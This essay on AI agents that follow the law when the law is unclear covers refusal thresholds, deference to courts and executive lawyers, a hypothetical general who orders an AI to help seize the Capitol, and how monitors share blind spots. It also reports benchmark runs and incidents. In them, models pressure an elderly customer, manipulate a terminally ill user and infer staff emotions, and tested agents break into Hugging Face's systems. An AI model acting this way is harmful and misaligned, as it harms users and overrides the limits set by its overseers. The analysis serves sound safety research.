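Extra care is little help when two people claim to be president. In *Legal Indeterminacy and Institutional Design*, Dorf (2003) observes that constitutional rules often don't give determinate answers to concrete disputes. He argues that people who agree on a principle such as "count every vote" often can't agree on what it requires, because the world is complicated and their moral views vary. In the 2000 presidential election, Florida law told officials to look for the voter's intent, but counties disagreed about whether a ballot with a dent and no hole showed one. The US Supreme Court stopped the recount by five votes to four, with George W. Bush 537 votes ahead.

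After the presidential election of 1876, Congress received competing results from several states. The US Constitution provides that "the votes shall then be counted" but doesn't make clear who decides which votes are valid. Congress created a commission of 15 members, which voted eight to seven to give every disputed electoral vote to the Republican, Rutherford Hayes. An agent with perfect knowledge of the law in December 1876 couldn't have worked out who would be president, because the commission didn't exist yet.

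Legislators can sometimes settle such a question after a narrow escape. Before Congress met to count the votes on 6 January 2021, the lawyer John Eastman argued that the vice president could reject some states' votes or delay the count. Most constitutional lawyers thought he was wrong, but the 1887 statute on counting was so badly written that it left him room to argue it. In 2022 Congress amended the statute to make clear that the vice president has no such power. The amendment settles only that question, and the next dispute will probably be about a different one.

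The claim that the gravest harms fall under settled law is therefore mostly right about killing, robbery and sabotage, but least reliable about seizing power. This exception is serious because O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan insist on law-following mainly for AI agents with the government's coercive powers.

The core still helps in a constitutional crisis. Soldiers or military agents who don't know who the president is can know that they mustn't murder election officials, whoever gives the order. But a president might order them to guard a counting centre and let nobody in. That may be ordinary policing if she won the election or part of a coup if she lost, and the agents can't work out which from the law of murder, theft and extortion.

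## What an agent should do when legality is uncertain, and who decides

An agent that can't tell what the law requires still has to do something, whether it is guarding a counting centre or preparing a bid that is due at noon. Its designers can't make the law clearer, but they can give the agent a definite procedure for doubtful cases. A good procedure prevents most serious violations without making the agent useless, and it works even when the agent's user wants a different answer.

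In the research agenda at the end of the Fordham article, O'Keefe and colleagues ask how an agent should decide whether an act is likely to be illegal, and how rigorously it should follow the law when it isn't sure. They consider letting the agent rely on its own judgment or having it predict how a court would rule, and see difficulties in both.

### The agent's own reading

An agent could study the statutes and cases and act on the interpretation it finds most convincing. This works at any hour and for questions that no court will hear. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that an agent might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and threaten the stability of the legal order by acting on them.

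Some scholars have argued that the Constitution, as originally understood, gave Congress no power to make paper money legal tender. The Supreme Court rejected that view in 1871, and the economy now depends on its ruling. If an agent that handles payments for the US Treasury preferred the scholars' argument and acted on it, it would stop the payments.

A human official with an eccentric reading of the law would do little damage, because few of her colleagues would share it. If a department replaces 10,000 officials with copies of one agent, either all the copies or none of them will probably share that reading.

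The risk of motivated reasoning is also greatest when the agent relies on its own reading of the law, because it would then be judging its own argument for copying the price lists.

### Predicting a court

O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing to have the agent predict how a court would probably decide. Most American lawyers accept that it is the courts' job to say what the law is. An agent using this method would keep making the Treasury's payments, since no court is likely to abolish the dollar. Prediction is a poor theory of what law is, because a judge can't decide a case by predicting her own ruling. But O'Keefe and colleagues point out that it may still be a sensible way for everyone else to act when the law is uncertain.

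A capable agent could improve its odds in court by bribing or intimidating the judge, hiding evidence, committing perjury or persuading the president to issue a pardon. None of this would make the act legal, so the agent should ignore these possibilities when it predicts how a court would rule. O'Keefe and colleagues use the "Erie guess" as a model, named after the 1938 case *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins*. Federal courts often have to apply state law, and if the state's own decisions are inconclusive, they predict how its highest court would rule. A federal judge making an Erie guess can't reason that the swing vote on the state court is easy to bribe, and an agent's predictions should be under similar limits.

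Those limits exclude corruption but leave some harder cases. The federal appeals court for the western states would probably not treat copying public pages as hacking, while a court elsewhere might. The construction firm's agent could run the copying from a server in California to improve the odds of getting the friendlier court. It could also learn which trial judges tend to favour website owners. Neither step is corrupt, and O'Keefe and colleagues don't say whether an agent may consider such facts. An Erie guess is about one particular court, so designers could require the agent to predict how the highest court with authority where the harm occurs would rule if it knew all the facts, which would make the server's location irrelevant.

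Sometimes it is unclear which court's ruling to predict. Charlotin (2026), in *AI & Law Stuff*, gives the example of a French government adopting its budget by ordinance, which has never happened. Nobody is entirely sure whether the Council of State or the Constitutional Council could review it. He also warns that a party can fill a gap in the published commentary with its own views and expect the other side's AI to find them and be influenced. The construction firm could do this to its own agent by posting a few scholarly articles arguing that copying price lists is legal.

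Auditors would need to know what an agent's prediction is based on. An agent might put the chance that copying is legal at 70 per cent because of precedent, or because the judge is known to be swayed by gifts. In the workshop proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues discuss argument graphs, which use symbols to set out each legal argument and its links to the conclusion, so that a reader can check the steps. Researchers have used them to analyse US trade secret law and the rules on who owns a wild animal. A graph would help an auditor spot an improper reason, provided that it showed what drove the agent's answer. The proceedings also note that judges often deliberately leave part of their reasoning out of published opinions, which are most of what an agent has to learn from.

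Prediction works worst for questions that no court will decide. In March 2011 President Obama ordered air strikes on Libya, which were legally controversial because Congress had not authorised them (Goldsmith 2018). A 1973 statute generally requires a president to end "hostilities" within 60 days unless Congress approves. Around 10 May the White House Counsel, Bob Bauer, warned Obama of a "looming" legal problem. The acting head of the Office of Legal Counsel and the Pentagon's chief lawyer thought that the continuing strikes counted as hostilities. Bauer and the State Department's legal adviser disagreed, and Obama adopted their view. Some members of Congress sued, but a judge dismissed the case because they had no standing.

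An agent that planned strikes in June 2011 could have predicted quite confidently that no court would stop them, but it couldn't have inferred from this whether they were legal. It could also have tried to predict how a court would rule if it agreed to hear the case, but with so few decisions to go on, that prediction would have been little more than the agent's own reading of the statute.

### How much doubt is too much

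A prediction about whether an act is illegal is a probability, so the agent also needs a threshold above which it refuses to act. O'Keefe and colleagues are open to some legal risk but don't propose a specific threshold.

Suppose an agent receives 1,000 tasks. It correctly classifies 970 as lawful or unlawful. The other 30 are doubtful, and each has a 30 per cent chance of being unlawful, so on average 9 are unlawful and 21 lawful.

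| Rule for the 30 doubtful tasks | Expected violations | Expected lawful tasks lost | Human reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse if the chance of illegality is above 50% | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse if it is above 20% | 0 | 21 | 0 |
| Refer all 30 to a reviewer who is always right | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Refer all 30 to a reviewer who is wrong one time in ten | about 1 | about 2 | 30 |

The choice between 50 and 20 per cent depends on how bad a violation is, so no single threshold suits every law. Let H be the harm from a violation, B the value of a lawful task, and p the chance that the task is unlawful. Carrying out the task has an expected harm of p × H, and refusing it gives up an expected benefit of (1 − p) × B. Refusing is therefore better when p is greater than B ÷ (B + H). A threshold of 50 per cent makes sense if a violation does as much harm as a lawful task does good, and 20 per cent if it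 does four times as much. If the possible violation is a killing, with H a thousand times B, the threshold falls to about 0.1 per cent.

Designers should fix a threshold in advance for each type of law rather than let the agent work out B afresh for each job. Suppose a violation does 4 million of harm. If the contract is worth 1 million to the construction firm, the agent refuses when the chance that the work is illegal is above 20 per cent, but if the contract is worth 36 million, it refuses only above 90 per cent. The agent would then accept almost any legal risk for a large enough contract, which is the same problem as treating lawfulness as one goal among several.

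The table also assumes that the agent knows the chance of a violation is 30 per cent. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's test, one model usually gave the same answer every time to questions that had divided appeals judges. An equally overconfident agent might estimate the chance at 5 per cent for each doubtful task, and both thresholds would then let all 9 expected violations through. An agent strongly biased towards finishing a task could get under a 20 per cent threshold just by shading its estimate from 21 to 19 per cent.

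The estimate can also depend improperly on traits such as the requester's sex. The workshop proceedings describe an agent that learns in training that men commit more violent crimes than women, and so refuses a man's request but grants the same request from a woman. This could happen if the agent refused requests above a 20 per cent risk and put the risk at 22 per cent for him and 18 per cent for her. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that this way of avoiding illegal acts could itself break the law against discrimination.

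The 30 doubtful tasks may all depend on the same legal question, such as whether copying public web pages is legal. In that case, the expected number of violations is still 9, but the actual number will be either 30 or none. One good answer to that question would settle all 30 tasks, so referral would take much less effort than it appears to in the table.

Very cautious agents could make that answer harder to get. O'Keefe and colleagues think legal systems probably need some disobedience to evolve. If every agent refuses to copy price lists, no website owner sues, so no court rules. But a test case doesn't always require a secret violation. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, hiQ, the company doing the copying, went to court itself. An agent that declined to copy the price lists could suggest that the firm's owner also go to court, though a lawsuit would not settle the question by noon.

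### Asking a human

The workshop proceedings borrow the term "algorithmic resignation" for an arrangement in which an organisation hands decisions back to unaided people, depending on factors such as how uncertain the system is and how expert its users are. An agent that consulted a lawyer about every legal question would lose much of its efficiency, as O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge. Referring 30 questions in 1,000 tasks seems tolerable, but even that becomes expensive at large scale. An agent that handles a million tasks a day would refer 30,000 of them, and the organisation would need about 1,500 reviewers if each could deal properly with 20 a day. It would be tempted to hire 50 and have them approve referrals without proper review.

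A careful reviewer can correct the agent's mistakes on a difficult legal question that has an answer. If the question has no answer, she can only make a choice, and her choice is better than the agent's only if she has the authority to make it or will be held accountable for it.

The lawyer also has to be independent of the user, so she can't be on the construction firm's payroll. When the CIA asked government lawyers in 2002 what counted as torture, they answered that physical pain had to be as intense as the pain of a serious injury, such as organ failure. An outside lawyer would be safer, but might have to see confidential bids, medical records or military plans.

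Armies have long experience with subordinates who doubt an order. Shulkitas (2026), in *The Discipline of Refusal*, explains that US officers must refuse manifestly unlawful orders, such as an order to fire on noncombatants. Lieutenant William Calley's conviction for the My Lai massacre in Vietnam made it clear that a soldier can't plead that he was following orders if a person of ordinary sense would have known they were unlawful. Otherwise, US military law presumes that an order is lawful, and a soldier disobeys at his own risk. In the 1,000-task example, an agent with a soldier's duties would carry out all 30 doubtful tasks.

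Shulkitas proposes a duty between obeying and refusing, which he calls "deliberative friction", for orders that are lawful but seem to threaten the constitutional structure. The officer puts the concern in writing to the commander and sends a copy to an inspector general, an official who investigates complaints. The commander still decides what happens. One officer usually sees only a fragment of a larger pattern, but an institution with a wider view can use the written records to put the fragments together.

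Designers could use the same procedure for legal doubts. An AI agent could easily write 30 objections, and an inspector who received objections from thousands of agents might notice that all of them concerned the same minister. This would suit reversible acts, such as wrongly freezing a bank account. If the order to kill Senator Stephens had been of doubtful legality, the procedure wouldn't have saved him, because the inspector would have read the objection after the bus went off the bridge.

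People also need accurate information to judge an order. In *How Far Should Military Obedience Go?*, the retired Army Reserve colonel Huber discusses the US strikes on suspected drug boats, which the administration calls legal but many legal experts do not. He argues that a lawyer's reassurance doesn't remove the duty to refuse a clearly unlawful order, but that troops can recognise one only if they have accurate facts, honest legal advice and room to speak up. An AI agent may depend even more on what its superiors tell it, since they can control everything it reads.

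### When doing nothing is illegal

If no suitable person is available, the agent could abstain. This is usually lawful, because most criminal law forbids acts, and people seldom have a legal duty to help a stranger. For example, an agent that leaves the price lists alone breaks no law.

But the law sometimes requires action. US banks must report suspicious transactions, generally within 30 days of detecting them. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatens to kill someone may have to take steps to protect the intended victim. If a construction firm has contracted to build a bridge, an agent that stops ordering steel while it considers a question of import law may put the firm in breach.

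It can also be unclear what counts as doing nothing. Suppose the prison warden orders the pharmacy's agent to withhold a prisoner's medicine, and the agent, unsure whether the warden has that power, stops handling the prescription. The prisoner loses his eyesight just as he would have if the agent had obeyed. In that case the better default is to continue the existing treatment and ask for instructions. The same default works badly in a disputed election. If troops loyal to the losing candidate already hold the counting centre, agents that leave things as they are help the loser.

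In war, an agent may have no cautious option. O'Keefe and colleagues note that an autonomous weapon that is too permissive harms civilians, while one that wrongly refuses to attack a lawful target endangers the soldiers who rely on it. The law doesn't give a formula for avoiding both errors. An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected "military advantage", but according to a statement quoted in the proceedings, "no abstract calculations" of that advantage are possible.

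Sometimes the law favors one error over the other. A US bank is legally protected from being sued for reporting a legitimate transaction, but it may be penalized for failing to report a criminal one. An agent that reports when in doubt is therefore erring on the side the law favors.

### The president's lawyers

Most of these procedures end with someone who has interpretive authority, the power to decide for others what the law requires. In the US executive branch, the president has this power and usually delegates it to the attorney general, who delegates it to the Office of Legal Counsel. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require the executive branch to use agents that would sometimes refuse to follow the president's interpretation, or whether that would intrude on the president's authority.

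If agents must accept the official interpretation of the law, the law is only as reliable a backstop as the office that interprets it. Bauer, in *The National Security Lawyer, In Crisis*, describes the Office of Legal Counsel's (OLC's) pledge to give the executive the "best view" of the law while "facilitating" its policies where possible. Those aims can conflict, as they did over interrogation. *OLC's Strange Opinion on Private Advisers* criticises a more recent opinion on whether executive privilege can cover a president's communications with private advisers. The White House hadn't named an adviser or a subject, and the critics say OLC overstated the law on a point with no precedent.

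A president can also choose whose advice to take. *The Law Presidents Make* (2017) asks what presidents are trying to achieve when they design the legal review of their own decisions, and notes that legal constraint can be difficult or impossible to distinguish from political calculation. In 2011 Obama received conflicting legal advice and chose the view that let the strikes continue. An agent bound to the executive's official interpretation would have accepted either choice, so the statute would have constrained it only as much as Obama wanted.

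Letting an agent reject the official interpretation is also unattractive, because the agent could then overrule an elected president on a disputed question of war powers, using a reading it learned from a private company's training. Rasmussen and Kwan (2026) argue in *Who Checks the President?* that elected officials, constitutional institutions and the public should check contentious policies, not the military. That argument applies at least as strongly to unelected software.

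As a compromise based on the military's rule, an agent could accept the official interpretation unless it is manifestly wrong. This seems the best option for ordinary government work. But it wouldn't reliably stop an agent from following a bad opinion that is skilfully argued, since Justice Department officials disagreed for years about how seriously to fault the lawyers who wrote the 2002 memorandum.

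### A general with a memorandum

In *Hard cases for AI behavioural design* (October 2026), Tom Davidson, a researcher at the AI research organisation Forethought, argues that once AI systems refuse illegal orders, the "operationalisation" of the law becomes critical. By this he means how designers turn "follow the law" into working rules, and above all whether an agent judges legality for itself or defers to human legal authorities.

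His first hard case is the clash between orders and domestic law. In his scenario, General Rennick commands a corps of autonomous vehicles, drones and robots through a single AI system. Rennick tells the system that foreign intelligence has compromised the civilian government, and orders it to secure the Capitol, the White House and the Pentagon, jam Congress's communications and disperse the crowds gathering to protest.

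In the harder version, Rennick also presents a memorandum, sent through verified channels, in which the Office of Legal Counsel concludes that the deployment is lawful under the Insurrection Act. The Act allows the president to use troops inside the country in some emergencies. The AI finds the legal reasoning unsound, and apart from the memorandum it has no evidence that anyone has invoked the Act. It doesn't know that the new head of the office is an associate of Rennick's. If it obeys, it may be helping with a coup that the Supreme Court would regard as illegal. If it refuses, it puts its own legal judgment above that of a legitimate human authority. Davidson does not offer a solution.

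He is right that the instruction to follow the law doesn't settle the case, because three agents could all truthfully be described as law-following and still not all act the same way. An agent that relied on its own reading of the law would refuse Rennick. An agent that predicted the ruling of a court with all the facts would probably refuse too. An agent that deferred to the executive's lawyers would send in the drones.

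The agent can, however, check some facts without resolving the legal argument, which makes the case easier than it looks. The Insurrection Act gives its powers to the president, not a general, and requires a president who uses troops under it to issue a proclamation ordering the insurgents to disperse. The agent can ask to see the proclamation. No plausible reading of the Act allows a general to jam Congress's communications, so the agent can refuse that part of the order at once. Designers could build in such checks for the few orders that could end constitutional government, and require more than one branch to confirm those orders.

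Checks of this kind wouldn't stop a president who gave the order herself and issued the proclamation. A federal law bars troops from places where elections are held, except to repel armed enemies of the United States. Loren Voss and Natalie Orpett argue that the Insurrection Act doesn't override this ban, in an article summarised in Dog Shirt Daily's *Off to Cause a Kerfuffle*. If they are right, invoking the Act isn't enough to let troops guard a polling station on election day. But a president's lawyers could argue the opposite, or that a counting centre three days later isn't a place where an election is held.

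A commenter on Davidson's summary added that a model might behave correctly in every ordinary case and still fail when the authorities around it are lying. Developers can check for this before a crisis by testing the model with false memoranda, though the worry about performative compliance applies to those tests too.

### One judge and every agent

Giving the courts the last word risks giving individual judges too much power. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine that a single trial judge could change the interpretation of the law for every law-following agent. The pressure on judges to use this power would grow as agents did more. Even if every judge acted in good faith, the arrangement would amplify one person's legal philosophy, and a mistake would do more harm than in a decentralised system.

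At present, other judges can disagree with a trial judge's ruling, and officials outside the case may wait for an appeal. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the US Supreme Court held that federal judges probably can't issue nationwide orders protecting people who aren't parties to the case. That limit wouldn't remove the danger, because agents that predict how courts will rule treat each new ruling as evidence. Thousands of them might change their conduct overnight even though no order applied to them.

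O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a panel of trial judges, chosen at random from around the country, should hear disputes about the law that governs these agents. Congress already assigns certain election cases to three-judge panels. If one judge in five holds an eccentric view, a single randomly chosen judge will hold it 20 per cent of the time, but a majority of a random three-judge panel will hold it only about 10 per cent of the time. Random selection also stops litigants from choosing a judge known to be sympathetic. A panel doesn't help against a mistake that most judges share, and it will seldom rule within hours.

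### The developer's version of the law

Few doubtful cases will reach a panel or a president. In the rest, the developer's written rules will largely determine what the agent does, because they specify which authorities it consults, how much doubt it tolerates and what it does while it waits. In the workshop proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues say that designing a law-following agent means being comfortable with the automatic, large-scale execution of such choices. They mention research on what would happen if automated monitoring replaced selective enforcement of Europe's data protection rules. Provisions that the authorities rarely enforce could begin to constrain people's conduct, even where legislators never wanted them applied so aggressively.

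Some researchers hope to reduce the developer's discretion by turning legal texts into formal logic. Dog Shirt Daily quotes Scott Shapiro, a legal philosopher at Yale, whose laboratory converted insurance regulations into logic so that a program could deduce answers to actuarial exam questions. He argues that predictions aren't good enough for legal compliance, and that with a deduction the conclusion either follows from the rules or doesn't. Cognizant's *Can We Build the Law Into How Robots Act?* (2026) describes a planner that predicts the results of a robot's possible actions, checks them against encoded laws and removes the illegal actions. The planner substantially improved compliance in a simulation. The company reports trouble when the robot misperceives its surroundings, and in turning abstract legal judgments into exact physical limits.

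Formal logic makes the agent consistent and lets an auditor see which rule produced an answer. It doesn't settle Hart's question about the toy car, because whoever encodes the park rule must first decide whether "vehicle" includes toys. The programmer then makes that decision once for every park, instead of leaving it to the agent.

OpenAI said in July 2026 that companies like it should help inform decisions about national security, "not make them alone" (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The same statement lists uses of its technology that OpenAI's defence contracts forbid, including "high-stakes automated decisions". If the contracts don't define "high-stakes", OpenAI and the Pentagon will settle between them which decisions count.

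A public body could take over some of this work. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the government might run agents only on chips that do not support an agent unless a private or governmental body has certified that the agent follows the law. The certifier would then also have authority to interpret the law. If its test included a question about copying price lists and marked "refuse" as the right answer, agents across the country would refuse, even though no court or legislature had decided the question.

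Legislators could instead fix the main choices themselves, such as the threshold for each type of law and the order in which agents consult authorities. Publishing those choices would let people object to them. But if a public rule required military agents to defer to the Office of Legal Counsel, someone like General Rennick would know to capture that office first.

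## Whether other safeguards catch what the legal one misses

Even a sensible procedure for doubtful cases will let some harmful acts through, and the reply to the objection about unsettled law depends on other safeguards to stop them. Those safeguards have to work where the law is unclear. They also shouldn't all miss the same acts, because three safeguards with the same gaps would stop little more than one would.

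### The cost of shared mistakes

Suppose, for illustration, that the construction firm's agent works under a legal constraint, a monitoring program and an employee who reviews its actions, and that each of the three misses 10 per cent of harmful acts. If the misses are independent, one harmful act in 1,000 gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Suppose that all three safeguards misjudge the same 50 of every 1,000 harmful acts, perhaps because the law on them is unsettled and each safeguard treats them as legal. Each safeguard also misses 50 of the other 950, independently of the other two. It still misses 100 acts in 1,000, so testing any one safeguard gives the same result as before. But all 50 shared misses get through, plus an average of about 0.14 other acts. That is about 5 per cent of harmful acts, roughly fifty times as many as when all the misses were independent.

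More generally, suppose each safeguard misses a share m of harmful acts, and a share s of those misses comes from acts that all three misjudge. The share of harmful acts that gets past all three safeguards is then sm + (1 − sm) × ((m − sm) ÷ (1 − sm))³. The table sets m at 10 per cent.

| Share of each safeguard's misses that all three have in common | Harmful acts that get through, per 1,000 | Compared with independent misses |
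|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | – |
| 1% | 2 | twice as many |
| 10% | 11 | 11 times as many |
| 50% | 50 | 50 times as many |
| All | 100 | 100 times as many |

Even a 1 per cent overlap in what the safeguards miss doubles the number of harmful acts that get through. Once the overlap is large, adding safeguards doesn't help much. A fourth independent safeguard would cut the rate from 1 act in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, but a fourth that misjudges the same 50 acts as the others still lets all 50 through. Retraining the monitor to catch more of the acts that only it misses also has almost no effect.

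### How unclear law could cause them

The simplest cause is using the same model twice. A company that buys an agent from one developer may well build its monitoring program on a model from the same family. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that a model can be very consistent even on questions that divided appeals judges. If such a model concludes that copying the price lists is legal, a second copy checking the work will probably agree, so its agreement is little evidence that the copying is legal.

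A monitor from another developer should help, though perhaps less than the company hopes. Kolt and colleagues point out that AI training data contains extensive collections of case law, legislation and legal treatises. Rival models have therefore probably learned law from many of the same texts. If most published commentary favors one answer to an open legal question, the models may all give that answer.

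Safeguards that look unrelated to law can also depend on it. Kolt and colleagues give several examples. Llama Guard, Meta's filter for harmful text, uses a list of hazards based on legal categories. A benchmark from the industry group MLCommons has categories for violent crime, defamation and intellectual property. Usage policies such as Google's forbid customers to use AI to break the law, and model specifications require the model itself to comply with the law. If a company's specification, filter and usage policy all refer to the same statute, and that statute doesn't settle whether copying the price lists is legal, the three safeguards together don't settle it.

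A filter based on a legal category can still work where the law itself is unsettled. For example, a filter trained on thousands of threats and attack plans will probably flag a message about steering a campaign bus off a bridge, whatever the courts decide about presidential immunity. Intellectual property violations are harder to identify, because whether copying infringes someone's rights can depend on defences that lawyers argue about for years. The filter and a law-following AI are therefore more likely to make the same mistakes about information and money than about killing, which is somewhat reassuring about the gravest harms.

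Human reviewers can make the same mistake for a different reason, by treating "not clearly illegal" as permission. Suppose the employee who reads the construction firm's bid wonders where the rival's prices came from and asks the firm's lawyer. The lawyer says that the legality of copying them is arguable and that no court in the region has forbidden it, so the employee approves the bid. Her job was to decide whether the copying was fair to the rival, which she could have done without a lawyer, but she relied on the legal answer instead. The monitoring program may also fail to flag the copying if it is instructed to flag illegal conduct and finds nothing clearly illegal.

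Unclear law doesn't have to make all three safeguards miss the same harmful act. If each one stopped any act whose legality was in doubt, they would still agree with one another, but their false alarms would block some of the firm's lawful work. Designers can choose between these errors. They could let the agent proceed under moderate doubt and have the monitor call a person when it detects the same doubt. The firm has a commercial reason to make every safeguard permissive, and a dishonest owner has an even stronger one.

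### Limits that need no legal judgment

Some safeguards work the same way whatever the law turns out to mean. A program that limits the agent to 50 pages a day on any one website stops it from copying the price lists in bulk, whether or not the copying counts as hacking. A cap on spending without approval stops it from hiring fifty people to copy them by hand, and nobody has to decide whether that would defeat the purpose of the rival's terms of use.

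Kevin Schawinski, who runs Modulos, a Swiss company that sells software for governing AI, recommended controls of this kind to Raconteur, a business magazine. He wants a check that an agent must pass before it moves money, sends an email or changes a record, a log of everything it does, and a named person who can stop it. He has a product to sell, but the example supports him, because safeguards that share a mistake miss the same acts. In it, 50 acts in 1,000 get past the legal constraint, the monitor and the reviewer. Adding a sophisticated second monitor that interprets the law as the first one does would still let all 50 through, while adding a crude access limit that misses half of all harmful acts, equally often whether they are legal or illegal, would cut the number to 25.

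Crude limits also stop useful work. An agent that can open only 50 pages a day on the town's website may not be able to read the full specification for the bridge. And some serious harms need little access or money. The criminals' agent threatened Kendall through an ordinary message, and the construction firm's agent can keep quiet about the closing date without using any tool. These limits therefore only partly make up for the protection that unsettled law fails to give.

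It also matters who sets the limits. The owner of the construction firm can raise her own spending cap whenever it gets in her way, but she can't raise her bank's limit on transfers or switch off a control built into the rival's website. Limits set by outsiders are therefore more likely to hold against the bad principals who motivate the proposal, but they are harder to impose on a government, which controls many of the systems its agents use.

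### Testing current models against European law

The discussion above concerns acts that safeguards miss because the law is unclear. How many of current agents' failures have that cause is a separate question.

The most direct evidence comes from LARA (Legal Assessment for Real-world Agents), a testing tool that Aithos, a Dutch non-profit research foundation, released in May 2026. Aithos put 12 leading models through ten simulated jobs, each built around one provision of European law. Four of the provisions came from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and covered transparency, data minimisation, purpose limitation and lawful processing. The other six came from the EU's AI Act and covered exploiting vulnerable people, inferring emotions, social scoring, concealing that one is an AI, subliminal manipulation and human oversight.

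In each simulation the model had the tools it needed for the job, such as email, calendars and customer records. A second AI system, the auditor, played the user and made up the results of the model's actions. It steered the conversation so that the model could reach its objective only by breaking the provision. Three judge models, one each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, then read the whole conversation alongside the text of the law, and each gave a pass or a fail. A human team that included lawyers reviewed the verdicts and overruled some.

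Across more than 3,000 runs, the models' average compliance ranged from 7 to 54 per cent. Aithos gives the figure for Mistral, the only European developer in the test, and Raconteur reports the other figures in the table.

| Model | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38% |
| Mistral's model | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 9% |
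| Kimi K2.6 | 7% |

A newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, led the public leaderboard on 8 June with 63 per cent, according to MolTrust (2026).

Aithos presents these rates as a way to compare models, not as a forecast of how often they will break the law in ordinary office use. It acknowledges that the models could not finish their tasks lawfully, so a model could pass only by giving up on its objective. It also acknowledges that it hadn't told the models to obey the law, and that the auditor could read a model's internal reasoning and use it to work out what kind of pressure would succeed.

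The tests also don't closely match the legal floor that O'Keefe and colleagues propose. Under their proposal, an agent's act is judged as if a human had done it, which misses the AI Act's special bans because those apply to AI systems. A human manager who reads her staff's emails to guess who is unhappy doesn't violate a ban on using AI to infer emotions. Designers would have to add such rules to the floor deliberately, and they might reasonably cover murder and extortion first.

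### Two tests that no model passed

Every model failed every run of two scenarios. In one, an elderly woman contacts a company's AI agent because notifications about a low battery and a software update have worried her. The company has told the agent to try to sell upgrades to all customers, and the models used her worry to press her into buying one. Claude Opus 4.7 suggested that her daughter might pay the extra €13. In the other, a team leader asks for an overview of how engaged his staff are, based on their workplace communications. The models provided one, and Aithos counted this as illegal emotion inference.

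It is doubtful whether the second request was illegal. The AI Act's ban refers to AI systems that "infer emotions of a natural person" in the workplace, and those words seem to cover emails. But the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing. The Commission reasons that the ban should have a similar scope to another article, which defines an emotion recognition system by its use of biometric data. It says that analysing written text, for example, falls outside the ban. According to Aithos' *No frontier model has acceptable levels of compliance*, Claude Opus 4.7 assessed the employees' mental state from "emails and activity". Under the Commission's interpretation, the ban probably does not cover reading the emails, although doing so might still break data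 protection law.

The Commission's guidelines are non-binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices*, and the bans need case-by-case assessment. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* agrees that the guidelines exclude written text from the ban, but finds other parts of the ban unclear, such as whether it covers moods as well as emotions, or a program that transcribes meetings and detects emotions only as a secondary function. The Dutch data protection authority thinks the ban also covers inferences about people's intentions, but the Forum doubts this.

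It is also unclear whether the AI Act protects the elderly customer. The Act forbids exploiting someone's age to distort their behaviour only if this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Pressing a worried pensioner to spend another €13 is shabby, but a court might not find the harm significant.

So the two scenarios in which every run failed may both involve lawful conduct. If Aithos weights the ten scenarios equally, counting both as passes would raise Claude Opus 4.7's pass rate from 54 to 74 per cent and Kimi K2.6's from 7 to 27. The general finding still holds, since Kimi K2.6, the weakest model, would still have broken the law in almost three-quarters of its runs.

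The emotion test is also a small example of the shared mistakes that could defeat layered safeguards. Three judges from three developers agreed that the models had broken the law, and human reviewers with legal training let the verdict stand. If the Commission is right, they were all mistaken. Using judges from different developers couldn't help much, because Aithos gave them all the same text, which left out the limit to biometric data found in a different article. The mistake made the test too strict, but a monitor and a reviewer who worked from the same incomplete extract of a statute could just as easily agree to let a harmful act through.

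Aithos reports that the AI verdicts matched human judgment 96.7 per cent of the time, but the human review was not fully independent. The reviewers started from the AI verdicts and corrected them where they saw a reason to, and people who review this way tend to accept the verdicts they are shown. Having lawyers judge a sample of the conversations without seeing the AI verdicts would be a better check.

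### Clear rules that agents break anyway

Other LARA results are hard to blame on unclear law. In one scenario, a financial company tells its AI assistant never to disclose which partners process customers' data, and a customer asks about this before sharing sensitive information. Claude Opus 4.7 questioned the instruction every time and usually refused to follow it, but complied in 8 per cent of runs. In another conversation, GPT-5.4 persuaded a terminally ill user that the best place for their savings was a 30-year annuity that would leave nothing to their heirs.

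Even in the emotion test, where the law is doubtful, that doubt doesn't seem to have decided the outcome. Claude Opus 4.7 resisted on ethical grounds and warned the user. It then did the work, citing the manager's authority and an instruction not to override explicit requests. Such a warning could still be useful if it reached someone with the power to stop the agent, but here it went to the manager who had made the request.

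A more serious case occurred in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A human who did the same would be unlikely to persuade a court that it was legal. The disputed parts of computer-access law concern public web pages and shared passwords, not intrusions like this one. Breaking in means getting past somebody's access controls, so the incident also shows that limits which need no legal judgment can fail.

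These failures suggest that the main problem at present is getting agents to follow rules that are already clear enough. Like the stress tests that Hernandez Delgado cited, they count against law-following AI, but not because the law is too unsettled, since clearer statutes would not have kept the agents out of Hugging Face.

If developers get better at preventing clearly illegal acts, unsettled law will account for a larger share of the harmful acts that agents still commit. Suppose users ask an agent to carry out 1,000 harmful acts, of which 950 are clearly illegal and 50 are legally unsettled. If it carries out 500 of the clearly illegal acts and all the unsettled ones, the unsettled ones make up 9 per cent of the harmful acts it commits. If better training cuts the 500 to 10 but doesn't reduce the unsettled acts, that share rises to 83 per cent. The agent does much less harm in total,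 but most of what remains is the kind that its other safeguards are also most likely to misjudge.

### Why a model obeys

Whether a legal constraint fails together with other safeguards also depends on why the agent obeys the law. Pratik Sachdeva and Noam Kolt's *Why AIs (Might) Obey the Law* (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Download of the Week*, 2026) surveys nine AI models on this question, adapting the surveys that the psychologist Tom Tyler used to study why people obey the law. Tyler considered four explanations: fear of punishment, personal morality, the disapproval of peers, and a sense of obligation to obey the law as such.

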